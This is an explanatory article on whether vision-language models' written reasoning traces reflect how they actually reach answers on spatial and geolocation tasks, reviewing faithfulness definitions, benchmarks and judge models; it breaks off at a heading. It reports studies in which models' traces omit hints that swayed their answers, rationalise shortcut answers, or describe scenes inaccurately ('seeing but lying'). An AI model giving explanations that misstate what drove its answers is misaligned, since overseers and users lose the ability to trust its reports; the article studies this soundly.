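# Reading the reasoning traces of vision-language models on spatial tasks

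## Reasoning traces in vision-language models and what they could be evidence of

A vision-language model (VLM) takes pictures and text as input and writes text. Many VLMs write out their reasoning before answering a question about a picture, in anything from a few sentences to several pages. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought (CoT). On a spatial question, such as which of two objects is in front, the trace typically names the objects, describes their relative positions and draws a conclusion. It reads like an account of how the model reached its answer.

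Many researchers assume that a reasoning trace reflects the model's internal computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on this assumption. Among papers on autonomous robots, 14 of 37 did. Whether the assumption holds depends partly on how vision-language models produce text and partly on what a reader hopes to learn from the trace.

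### From a picture to an answer

Most VLMs join a vision encoder to a language model. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a typical design. The encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a list of numbers, called a vector, for each. A small connecting network then merges every two-by-two block of these vectors into one vector, called a visual token, in the format the language model uses. Text also reaches the model as tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and the visual tokens are placed in the same sequence. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL also treats the patch vectors like the vectors of any other token.

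Each visual token in Qwen3-VL covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. *When to Think and When to Look* (Bi, Bellos and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of 2,304 tokens for the same picture in InternVL3.5, another open family of models. Google's Gemma 3 pools a picture into 256 tokens. A narrow gap between two objects can fall inside a single token, and whether the token keeps any information about the gap depends on the encoder. A model can preserve the layout of the scene even when the tokens are arranged in a sequence. In the newer Qwen3.5, each visual token keeps its two-dimensional coordinates, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

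The language model then writes one token at a time. Each new token can draw on the visual tokens, the question and everything the model has written so far. The trace is therefore part of the input when the model writes its answer, and the answer can be based on either the image or the trace.

The order of the input also matters. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that Gemma 3's visual tokens cannot attend to a question that follows the image, so in that order the model encodes the scene without information about which objects the user will ask about. It has to work out the relation between those objects later, while processing the question or writing its response. If it finishes by the end of the question, the answer is settled before the trace begins.

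### Prompted reasoning and trained reasoning

A model can answer directly, without writing out any reasoning first. Users can get a trace from an ordinary model by asking it to think step by step. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models to reason in writing before every answer. Bi and colleagues used both kinds. They prompted InternVL3.5 to reason, but it could still answer without a trace. Qwen3-VL's "thinking" variants always produced a trace because their prompt ends with a special marker that opens one.

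The Qwen Team first fine-tuned those variants on problems with long written solutions, after discarding solutions that had wrong final answers or looked like guesses without enough steps. The team then trained them on text from a stronger model, without pictures. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One part of this stage used about 30,000 problems whose answers a program could check. Another part rewarded replies for following the user's instructions and for being helpful, accurate and suitable in style.

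This recipe rewards correct answers and replies that users would want, and its filter favors traces that look like adequate reasoning. It doesn't directly reward a model for describing its own computation. Such training may well make traces more useful to the model, since useful traces lead to more correct answers, but a useful trace can still leave out much of what influenced the answer.

### What an outsider gets to read

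Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw trace, but this is now rare for commercial models. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, and recent Claude models return an empty field without that request. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on the raw trace of gpt-oss, an open-weight text model, and adds that the company's hosted models do not offer this for now. Those hosted models also reason before they respond, and OpenAI's developer guide, which currently recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for most such work, calls the hidden text "internal reasoning tokens".

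When a user asks a commercial model to justify its answer, the explanation in the visible reply is usually a few tidy sentences. The model may have written pages of other reasoning first, and in that case the explanation is neither the reasoning trace nor a summary of it.

A study's findings are limited by its access to the reasoning trace. A summary may omit something that was in the raw trace. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had this problem with OpenAI's o4-mini, which exposed only a summary, and with Gemini, which they had to prompt to repeat its reasoning in the reply. They warn that they may have undercounted for both. Experiments that edit a trace need even more access. Claude's interface requires users to return reasoning blocks unchanged and ignores any text they insert into an empty one. Studies that rewrite the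 reasoning must therefore mainly use open-weight models.

### Four kinds of sentence

A photograph shows a red mug on a kitchen counter, in front of a steel kettle and hiding part of its base. A user asks which of the two is closer to the camera. An invented trace might read as follows.

| Sentence in the trace | Type | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "The red object is a mug and the steel one is a kettle." | Object identity | The picture |
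| 2. "The mug covers part of the kettle's base." | Location or relation | The picture |
| 3. "This is a kitchen counter, and people usually keep the kettle at the back." | Inference from scene context | The picture for the first half, general knowledge for the second |
| 4. "So the mug is closer to the camera." | Conclusion | The earlier sentences, if they support it, and the picture |

Sentences 1 and 2 have grounding, meaning that some part of the picture makes each of them true or false. Sentence 2 also contains a written relation, the spatial relation that the trace states. A scene graph is a structured list of the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. If the photograph already has one, a reader can check both sentences by looking them up in it. The graph here would list a red mug, a steel kettle, a counter that both stand on, and the fact that the mug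 is in front of the kettle, but it would have no entry for where people usually keep kettles.

The second half of sentence 3 is a language prior, an expectation learned from text. A model could write it without any picture and then answer "the mug" based on it. Developers know that models can answer this way. When the Qwen Team assembled mathematics problems with pictures for its thinking models, it discarded every problem that a text-only model could solve. The report describes this filter only for mathematics.

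A prior of this kind can be a shortcut, which lets a model answer without making the inference the question was meant to test. Other shortcuts do use the picture. For example, a model asked which object is closer to the camera could always choose the one lower in the frame. This works nearly every time for objects on a flat counter, but it fails for a lamp that hangs close to the camera.

A sentence in a real trace often fits two of the table's categories. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) use a coarser division into perception steps, which refer to the picture, and reasoning steps, which build on what the model has already written. They had a VLM classify and check the steps of 300 traces, then compared its labels with those of two human annotators. Their best VLM judge scored 0.93 for agreement on the type of step and 0.69 on whether a perception step was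 true of the picture, where 1 is perfect agreement. Classifying a step is evidently easier than judging whether it is correct.

### Three senses of faithfulness

People who call a trace faithful may mean any of three things. Visual faithfulness means that the trace's description of the picture is accurate. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the trace in the way the trace implies. Articulation means that the trace mentions a factor known to have affected the answer.

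They can differ. Suppose the user adds "I think it's the mug" to the question, and a researcher who has run the question with and without this remark knows that it changes the model's answer from the kettle to the mug.

A trace can fail in visual faithfulness only. If the photograph is changed so that a clear gap separates the mug and kettle, the model might misread it and write that the user suggests the mug, that the mug covers the kettle's base, and that the answer is the mug for both reasons. If the researcher reverses the sentence about the overlap, the answer changes, as the trace would lead one to expect. The trace also includes the user's suggestion as a reason, so its only fault is that it describes an overlap that isn't in the photograph.

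If the mug is back in front of the kettle, the same sentences are all true. The model still answers "the mug" when the researcher reverses or removes the sentence about the overlap. The trace presents the overlap as a reason, but the overlap made no difference to the answer, so causal faithfulness fails. Articulation holds because the remark did affect the answer and the trace mentions it.

In the last case, the trace never mentions the remark. Without the remark, the model writes that the kettle looks larger and answers "the kettle". With it, the model writes about the overlap and answers "the mug". Both statements are true, and reversing the one about the overlap flips the answer, so the answer does depend on the trace. But the remark determined which evidence the model wrote down, and a reader could not tell this from the trace.

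The literature does not use these words consistently. Balasubramanian and colleagues test for articulation. They call a trace faithful only if it gives the biasing cue as a reason for the answer, and unfaithful if it dismisses the cue or never mentions it. Barez and colleagues set four conditions: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The first two together are causal faithfulness, and the third is a demanding form of articulation. The fourth is harder to place. They grant that it is "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason badly, but then describe all four as jointly necessary. None of the four conditions concerns whether a sentence is true of a picture, which is unsurprising because the framework grew out of work on text.

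### Through the trace or past it

Uppaal and colleagues draw a causal diagram of how a model produces its trace and answer. The picture and the question produce internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the model. One path leads from these features to the trace and then to the answer, and another leads from the features straight to the answer. A model that uses the second path may still write a trace, and the trace and answer will tend to agree because both come from the same features. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that the trace produced the answer.

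A correct answer is also weak evidence that the reasoning trace describes the picture accurately. In reported examples, models describe things that are not in the picture and still choose the right option, or describe the picture correctly and then draw the wrong conclusion. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which the text can fail to match the picture. Sometimes the model pays almost no attention to the relevant region and appears to guess or rely on a language prior. At other times it attends to the right region but writes a plausible explanation that contradicts what is there. The evidence comes partly from attention maps, which show where information could flow more reliably than they show how the model used it.

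Both paths can also be active at once. Barez and colleagues discuss evidence that language models often have several internal routes to the same result, and that another can take over when an experimenter blocks one. This makes some experiments hard to interpret. If deleting sentence 2 doesn't change the answer, the model did not need that sentence, but it may still have used the sentence when it was there.

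### Where the tests came from

The main tests come from 2023 work on text-only models. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces mention what influenced the answer. As Barez and colleagues recount, they rearranged multiple-choice prompts so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, and the traces gave reasons for the chosen option without ever mentioning its position.

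In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning trace. They collected 100 traces per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. In another, they had a language model write a mistake into one sentence, then let the original model continue from there.

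The results varied widely between tasks. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time, while on three sets of school science questions the figure was under 10%. Answers did not always depend most on traces where traces helped most. On the logic test LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on them more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Larger models relied on their traces less on most tasks, and Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its trace when it cannot do the task without one. If that carries over to pictures, a question like the one about the mug, which a capable VLM might answer without a trace, is unlikely to show causal faithfulness, and a question that takes several spatial steps is more likely to.

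These experiments predate models trained to reason, which mention planted cues more often, though still far from always. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged hints 59% of the time, against 7% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. In another study, the rate was about 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two figures for R1 suggest that the rate depends heavily on the choice of hints. Balasubramanian and colleagues found a similar increase in how often VLMs trained with reinforcement learning mentioned cues, but it was smaller when the cue was in the picture.

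Later work has also changed how to interpret a trace that doesn't mention a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) gave models text-only questions and either told them that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer or included the answer less openly. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the trace did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time. Such traces would usually be judged unfaithful, but Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the hint's influence ran through them.

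Let $x$ be the question and $x_h$ the question with the hint. Let $c$ and $c_h$ be the traces that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability that it gives the hinted answer. The direct effect of the hint is the average of

$$p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c),$$

where the hint is present but the trace comes from the question without it. The indirect effect is the average of

$$p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c),$$

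where the hint is gone but the trace written under its influence remains. In the example of the mug, that means deleting the user's remark, keeping the sentences the model wrote after reading it, and seeing whether the answer is still "the mug".

With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, and it was often about as large as the direct effect. The hint therefore worked partly through traces that never mentioned it, which is the last of the three cases above. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, showed a clear indirect effect on one of two datasets. When the hint was hidden in the prompt's metadata, the indirect effect was negative, meaning the trace made the hinted answer less likely.

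Two weaknesses limit the result. First, the language model that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it caught only 31% of the real mentions. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. Second, the traces sometimes state the answer outright. A model that reads "so the answer is B" in its own trace can copy it, and this alone would produce an indirect effect. In the trace about the mug, sentence 4 could produce the whole effect even if the model did not use the overlap in sentence 2.

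## Checking traces against a known description of the scene

Researchers can test a trace for visual faithfulness by comparing it with an independent record of the scene, such as a 3D scan of a room, a scene graph, or a list of the edits a researcher made to a photograph. The comparison needs only the text a model returns, so it works for commercial models as well as open ones. A person can do it by reading the traces, or a second model can do it when there are thousands.

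### Reading explanations by hand

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, did it by reading. Their benchmark, VSI-Bench, contains more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor spaces, such as how far the keyboard is from the television. The videos came from collections with 3D annotations of the objects, which gave the researchers the true sizes and positions. They asked Google's Gemini-1.5 Pro, the best of the 15 models they tested, to explain 163 of its poor answers. Human examiners then sorted the errors into four types:

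- visual perception, when the model missed an object or called it something else;
- linguistic intelligence, when it made a mistake in logic or arithmetic or misunderstood the question;
- relational reasoning, when it got a distance, direction or size wrong;
- egocentric-allocentric transformation, when it failed to convert the camera's view into a layout of the room.

The last two types, which Yang and colleagues count as spatial reasoning, made up about 71% of the errors. In one video, the camera pans right from the edge of a bed to a wall with a window. The question was about a route that reaches the bed from the door. The model's explanation used the camera's direction and said to turn right, but someone coming from the door would have to turn left. The model had identified the bed, wall and window correctly, and only the direction of the turn was wrong.

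According to the supplement to the conference version, *Thinking in Space* (2025), the model answered first and only then received the instruction "Please explain your answer step by step." The explanation therefore can't have helped produce the answer. The 71% describes mistakes in the explanations, and it applies to the original answers only if the model made the same mistakes when it answered. The sample consisted of all the wrong multiple-choice answers in a 400-question subset and the worse half of the numerical estimates, so it can't show how often a right answer came with a false explanation.

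Yang and colleagues also had Gemini-1.5 Pro draw maps. The model placed the center of each object on a ten-by-ten grid, and the researchers compared the distances between objects on this map with the true ones. They counted a distance as correct if it was off by no more than one square. The model got 64% right for the closest pairs, 35% for pairs about four squares apart, and none for pairs at opposite ends of the room. The researchers concluded that the model forms several local pictures of a space instead of a single global one. The scoring rule may account for part of this decline. If a map shrank every distance by 30%, a true distance of two squares would still count as correct and a distance of eight would not, although the map would be equally distorted everywhere.

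When Gemini-1.5 Pro drew a map before answering, its accuracy on questions about which object is closest rose from 46% to 56%. Its accuracy was 66% when it was given the true map on the same grid, and 78% with a finer true map of twenty by twenty squares. An accurate description of the scene evidently helped, but even with the finer map the model answered about one question in five incorrectly.

A reader who knows the true scene can sometimes see where an error came from. *From Indoor to Open World* (2026) gives the example of a bed in a miniature room. The bed is 0.75 meters long, but the written reasoning estimates its length from "common furniture dimensions", which is an openly stated language prior. If a model used the same prior but wrote only the estimate, a reader would see the error but not its source.

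Reading traces by hand is slow, and later benchmarks automated it. In *MMSI-Bench*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote the correct reasoning for each question so that a model could use it as a reference when sorting errors. For SpatialChain, a more recent benchmark, a model wrote the references from scene graphs.

### How SpatialChain builds its references

In *SpatialChain*, Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues (2026) started from GQA, a public collection of questions about photographs, each with a scene graph based on human annotations. They built their dataset in four steps.

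1. They kept 17 types of question that involve relations or comparisons between objects. This left 135,061 candidates for training. For testing, they kept the 1,000 questions with the longest formal structure, which favors questions that chain several relations together.
2. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, removed questions that a model could answer just by recognizing an object or one of its attributes.
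3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the question and the scene graph as text. It wrote out reasoning as though it were looking at the photograph, under instructions never to mention the graph.
4. The researchers discarded every chain that ended in the wrong answer.

Sousa and colleagues ended up with 28,350 training examples and 899 test examples, almost all with yes-or-no answers. Step 4 checks only the conclusion, so a reference chain can still contain a false step, as they acknowledge. The scene graphs can also contain errors.

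One test photograph shows a plate with a knife, a sandwich and some small birds. The question identifies the bread by its place on the knife's right, then asks whether the photograph shows any kittens further right than the bread. The reference chain places the knife on the left, the bread to its right and gray birds to the right of the bread, and concludes that there are no kittens. GPT-5.4, InternVL3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-8B all answered correctly. GPT-5.4's trace covered the same steps as the reference chain in two sentences. The trace from InternVL3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, only restated the question as a negative statement. The larger InternVL3.5-8B correctly reported a bird, then discussed outdoor dining and a possible waterfront in the background.

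This question should arguably have been removed in step 2. There are no kittens in the photograph, so a model can answer it without finding the knife or the bread, and a trace that included only their absence would be true and sufficient. Such questions may also explain a surprising result from Sousa and colleagues, who found that models did about two percentage points better on average on questions with several relations than on questions with one. The researchers infer that the main difficulty is perceiving a single relation, and that combining relations adds little. But if many of the longer questions can be answered by noticing that an object is absent, models would do well on them without combining relations.

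### From shared words to a judge model

The simplest way to compare a trace with its reference is to count the words they share. Sousa and colleagues used several such measures, including ROUGE-1, which ranges from 0 when no words match to 1 when all of them do. They also measured the fraction of objects in the scene graph that each trace mentioned.

For seven of the nine models, traces that led to correct answers overlapped significantly more with the references than traces that led to wrong ones. The differences were small. The largest was for Qwen3-VL-4B, which averaged 0.418 when right and 0.351 when wrong, while InternVL3.5-8B averaged 0.323 and 0.322. Every reference ends in the correct answer, so a trace that leads to a wrong answer would tend to share fewer words with it even if both described the scene identically. A trace also scores higher if it resembles Claude Haiku's style.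 Sousa and colleagues say that none of their conclusions about faithfulness depend on these measures.

Those conclusions come from a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded the traces. It received the question, the correct answer, the scene graph, and the tested model's trace and answer, but not the photograph. It separately scored the correctness of the answer, the faithfulness of the reasoning and the completeness of the reasoning from 0 to 1. The instructions for scoring faithfulness and completeness were as follows:

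| Score | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Reasoning rests on spatial evidence, such as relations and references to objects | Covers all the key steps |
| 0.5 | Mostly grounded, but some step has weak or missing support | Has the key idea but skips important steps |
| 0.0 | Invents things or contradicts the evidence | Too shallow, irrelevant or missing |

Faithfulness here is visual faithfulness with an added demand, that the trace cite spatial evidence for its conclusion. The shortcut rate is the share of correct answers whose traces score 0.5 or less:

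$$\text{shortcut rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers with faithfulness} \le 0.5}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

For example, one question asks whether there is a teddy bear to the right of the bears that hang from the ceiling. The trace repeats the question as a statement, and the model correctly answers yes. The trace doesn't contradict the scene graph, but it doesn't locate any of the bears or give evidence for the relation. The judge gave the trace 0.5 for faithfulness, so it counts as a shortcut. Two human annotators gave it an average of 0.3.

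### Results for nine models

The nine models include two versions of Qwen3-VL that Sousa and colleagues trained on SpatialChain's reference chains. The table gives length relative to the reference chains, which average about 145 words, and all other figures as percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy when the answer is yes | Accuracy when the answer is no | Trace length | Shortcut rate | Rate with a cutoff of 0.4 |
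|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on SpatialChain | 85.0 | 92.8 | 71.7 | 0.90 | 22.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on SpatialChain | 82.2 | 91.3 | 66.6 | 0.89 | 19.4 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 1.47 | 45.3 | 0.3 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 87.3 | 71.1 | 3.01 | 58.0 | 29.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 87.6 | 66.6 | 0.36 | 39.0 | 0.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 7.07 | 47.3 | 14.2 |
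| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 4.06 | 26.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78.4 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 5.89 | 26.4 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 0.25 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the traces. GLM-4.1-9B and InternVL3.5-4B tied for the highest accuracy among models without the special training but had two of the three highest shortcut rates. InternVL3.5-4B gave more than 700 correct answers, and over 400 of them came with traces that scored 0.5 or less. GPT-5.4 had the lowest accuracy and one of the lowest shortcut rates.

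The last column shows the rates when a trace has to score 0.4 or less to count as a shortcut. GLM-4.1-9B's rate falls from 45.3% to 0.3%, and only the two InternVL models stay above 3%. Most of the shortcuts are therefore traces that scored exactly 0.5, which the judge's instructions describe as "mostly grounded". Sousa and colleagues defend the original cutoff by arguing that a trace with this score typically just restates the question, like the one about the teddy bear. They found 14 traces that restate the question in a sample of 198. Such traces seem unlikely to make up most of GLM-4.1-9B's 45%, since its traces are on average longer than the references. The result for InternVL3.5-4B depends much less on the cutoff. Nearly 30% of its correct answers came with traces that the judge considered mostly ungrounded or false.

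Sousa and colleagues also found that six of the nine models were at least 16 percentage points more accurate when the right answer was yes than when it was no. They interpret this gap as a second sign of shortcuts, with models relying on language priors and confirming whatever the question describes. Yes is the right answer to 63% of the test questions, so a model that always answered yes would score 63% without using the picture.

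However, the two signs often disagree. GLM-4.1-9B doesn't lean toward yes but has a high shortcut rate. The two models trained on SpatialChain have the lowest shortcut rates but favor yes by 21 and 25 points, perhaps because most of their training examples had that answer. A lean toward yes can come from a language prior or from a model that examines the picture and says yes when unsure, and the gap alone doesn't show which.

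The test set also covers a narrow range of relations. Most of its questions are about left and right, and only about 15 begin with an "in front of" relation. Questions that depend on depth, like the one about the mug and the kettle, are rare.

### How reliable is the judge?

To check the judge, Sousa and colleagues had six people score 198 traces, 22 from each model, with two people scoring each trace. The annotators used the same instructions as the judge but saw the photograph instead of the scene graph. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two raters put the traces in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

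| Score | Human with human | Judge with one human | Judge with the two humans' consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The judge's faithfulness scores agree with a person's about as well as two people's scores agree with each other. Sousa and colleagues conclude that the judge performs as well as any rater could be expected to. That is fair, but people don't agree much with each other. The correlation between them is 0.44, so one person's ranking accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in another's. The instructions may be too vague for people to apply consistently, in which case both human and judge scores would be noisy.

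The judge's faithfulness scores differed from the human consensus by 0.27 on average. An error of this size can easily move a trace across the cutoff, so any single verdict of "shortcut" is unreliable. Averages over hundreds of traces are more reliable, if the judge doesn't consistently score too high or too low.

The measured shortcut rate depends heavily on the judge. A second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, scored every model more harshly. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose from 26% to 59%, and even the lowest rate, GPT-5.4's, was 37%. The order of the models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.88, so the comparison between models is better supported than any claim about how often a particular model takes shortcuts.

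The two judges' faithfulness scores for individual traces correlated at 0.74, well above the agreement between two people. Both judges read the scene graph without seeing the photograph, though, so they could be making the same mistakes. For example, Sousa and colleagues call InternVL3.5-8B's remark about a waterfront a hallucination, but a judge that has only the graph can't distinguish an invented waterfront from a real one that no annotator listed.

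In 56 of the 198 cases, the judge scored faithfulness low and the humans scored it high. These traces were as long as the ones the judge scored highly, at about 105 words, but they mentioned fewer spatial relations, an average of 7.7 compared with 10.4. The judge apparently favored traces that spelled out the relations, while people who could see the photograph accepted traces that spelled out fewer. The score thus partly measures how explicit a trace is, which seems a little unfair to models that were asked for "concise reasoning".

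Access to the trace also matters here. The texts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were about a third and a quarter as long as the references, respectively. Because both models' raw reasoning is hidden, the judge presumably graded summaries or short visible explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of 39% may reflect what the text left out more than how the model reasoned. Length alone doesn't explain the rates, since GPT-5.4 wrote even less and had a lower one. One trace from Qwen3-VL-8B ran to 13,000 words, reversed itself repeatedly and broke off without a conclusion. It still counted as a correct answer, and the judge gave it 0.2 for faithfulness.

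### Judging only the perception steps

A score for a whole trace combines whether the trace is true, whether it gives evidence, and whether that evidence supports the conclusion. Uppaal and colleagues check only whether the perception steps are faithful. Their judge is a VLM that sees the picture, so it needs neither a scene graph nor a reference chain. It first writes a detailed description of the picture, then separates the perception steps from the reasoning steps and marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful.

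In the trace about the mug, such a judge would check that the red object is a mug, that it covers part of the kettle's base and that the scene is a kitchen counter. If the claim about the overlap were false, the judge would flag only that sentence. This is more informative than a score of 0.5 for the whole trace, which doesn't identify the error.

The judge's agreement with human annotators depended on which model served as judge and, to a lesser extent, on its instructions. Uppaal and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation and consider anything above 0.6 acceptable. The older open model LLaVA-NeXT reached only 0.45 when judging whether perception steps were true, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both reached 0.66. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, with 0.69. Its score fell to 0.66 without the initial description of the picture, and to 0.65 when it had to give reasons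 along with its labels.

These figures are higher than the 0.49 for SpatialChain's judge, but the two studies used different statistics and different pictures. Uppaal and colleagues took their pictures from a benchmark of mathematics, science and natural images, and their traces from a single 7-billion-parameter model. Even so, raters may agree more readily on whether one sentence is true than on how well a whole trace is grounded.

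The method can miss false spatial relations, because the model often infers a relation from the objects' positions in the image. For example, it may note that the mug is near the bottom of the frame and the kettle is higher up, then conclude that the mug is closer. The two positions are perception steps, but the conclusion looks like a reasoning step, so the judge may never check whether it is true, even though it is what the user asked about. The judge is also a VLM, so it may misread depth or direction in the same pictures that the model misread.

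### Pictures with a known difference

Researchers can avoid relying on an incomplete scene graph or a fallible observer by editing images themselves, so that they know what changed. *SPD-Faith Bench* does this with realistic photographs, changing the color of an object, removing an object or moving one. GPT-4o planned the edits, an image-editing program made them, and people checked the results. The benchmark has 3,000 pairs of original and edited images, each with one to five differences, and the model has to say what changed. General knowledge about kitchens is little help with a photograph of one, because both versions are usually plausible.

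Of the twelve models tested, GLM-4.5V detected a change in 92.5% of the pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3 out of 100 for how well its reasoning matched the actual changes. On the same two measures, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 90.1 and 44.8, and GPT-4o scored 82.0 and 39.3. The researchers call this pattern "seeing but lying" and conclude that models perceive more than they faithfully report in their reasoning.

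The comparison overstates the gap. A model can tell that two pictures differ by noticing any one change, but to give an accurate account it must find every change and describe each correctly. Other scores from the same test suggest that GLM-4.5V missed many of the changes. It correctly identified about half of the objects that had moved and half of those that had disappeared. Its overall score for naming the kinds of object involved, which combines missed objects with false reports, was 69.6. The reasoning score of 58.3 is only modestly lower. Some of the model's false accounts probably came from failing to see the change.

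Qwen3-VL-235B's claims that an object had moved were right only 56% of the time, compared with 95% for its claims about changes of color. Several other models showed the same weakness. Claims about movement in these traces therefore deserve more suspicion than claims about color.

The researchers also asked about each pair twice, once whether the pictures were the same and once whether they were different. A model that answers yes to both contradicts itself. Among pairs with a single difference, GPT-4o did so on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, where the changed area was smaller. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 16.5% and 37.5%. The researchers suggest that models guess when they can't make out a detail, instead of expressing uncertainty.

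But some of the open-weight models contradicted themselves less often in the hard cases. InternVL2.5-8B did so in 32.5% of the easy cases and only 12.5% of the hard ones. It may have missed the small changes completely, and so consistently but wrongly called the pictures the same. A low contradiction rate is therefore a good sign only if the model also detects the difference.

### Grounded steps and unfamiliar scenes

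If models that write accurate traces really rely on the picture, they should cope better with unfamiliar scenes. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues tested this in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), using short videos, navigation through buildings and household tasks. They replaced the judge model with specialized tools. A parser extracted claims about objects, actions, times and spatial relations from each step of a trace. Object detectors, trackers and action-recognition software then checked each claim against the video.

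If a trace has $N$ steps and $g_i$ is the share of claims in step $i$ that the tools could confirm, the step grounding rate is

$$\mathrm{SGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i.$$

A step that mentions three objects, two of which are in the scene, contributes 0.67. The researchers left out the roughly 14% of steps that the tools could not assess. Some of these were abstract claims or involved hidden objects, and about one in eleven involved complex relations. The tools' labels matched those of human annotators on 86% of 120 steps.

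The measure responds to content. When the researchers swapped left and right, exchanged objects and reversed the order of events, GPT-4V's rate fell from 68.3% to 29.4%. Grammatical text about randomly chosen objects and relations scored about 18%.

Across eight models and three benchmarks, the step grounding rate correlated at 0.83 with how much accuracy a model kept in unfamiliar settings, such as buildings it had not seen before. Rahman and colleagues call this a "behavioral law" and describe grounding as a capability distinct from accuracy. In support, they report that the correlation was still 0.68 after they adjusted for accuracy, and 0.78 among five models of about the same size.

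Their own results make the second claim hard to accept. On all three benchmarks, the eight models rank in the same order by accuracy as by grounding. GPT-4o is always first, and CLIP-ViL, a much smaller and older model, is always last. With only eight models, it is very hard to separate the effect of grounding from that of general ability. The 24 data points behind the main correlation are the same eight models counted three times. The models are also old. GPT-4o is the strongest, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

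### True descriptions and the causes of answers

All these checks compare a text with a scene. They don't show how the model arrived at its answer, although the term "shortcut rate" suggests that they do. In the teddy bear example, the model may have located the hanging bears and the one to their right, settled the question internally, and then written a single sentence, or it may have agreed with the question without checking the image. Either way, the text and the score of 0.5 would be the same.

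A high score is just as ambiguous. If a model chose "the mug" from a language prior and then described the overlap accurately, SpatialChain's judge could give the trace full marks, and a judge of perception steps would find no errors.

An error in the trace is somewhat more revealing when it matches an error in the answer. If a model writes that the kettle covers the mug and then answers "the kettle", the false sentence and the wrong answer probably have a common origin. The model may have misread the picture once, with the misreading shaping both, or it may have written the false sentence and then relied on it. Even a complete description of the scene can't show which of these happened.

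## Explanations of where a photograph was taken

Geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, a master's student there and the reigning world champion of the geography game GeoGuessr, worked out the location of a country road in a photograph. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which pointed to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were wide and flat, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly chose Galicia.

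Asking where a photograph was taken suits the study of reasoning traces because the place has to be inferred, whereas anyone can see that a mug overlaps a kettle. A model infers the place from objects and their surroundings, and its explanation is supposed to list them. A reader can check both whether the place is right and whether the listed objects are in the picture. Each clue also depends on a claim about the world, such as where flat signposts are common, which can be false even when the photograph does show a flat signpost.

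### Explanations from expert players

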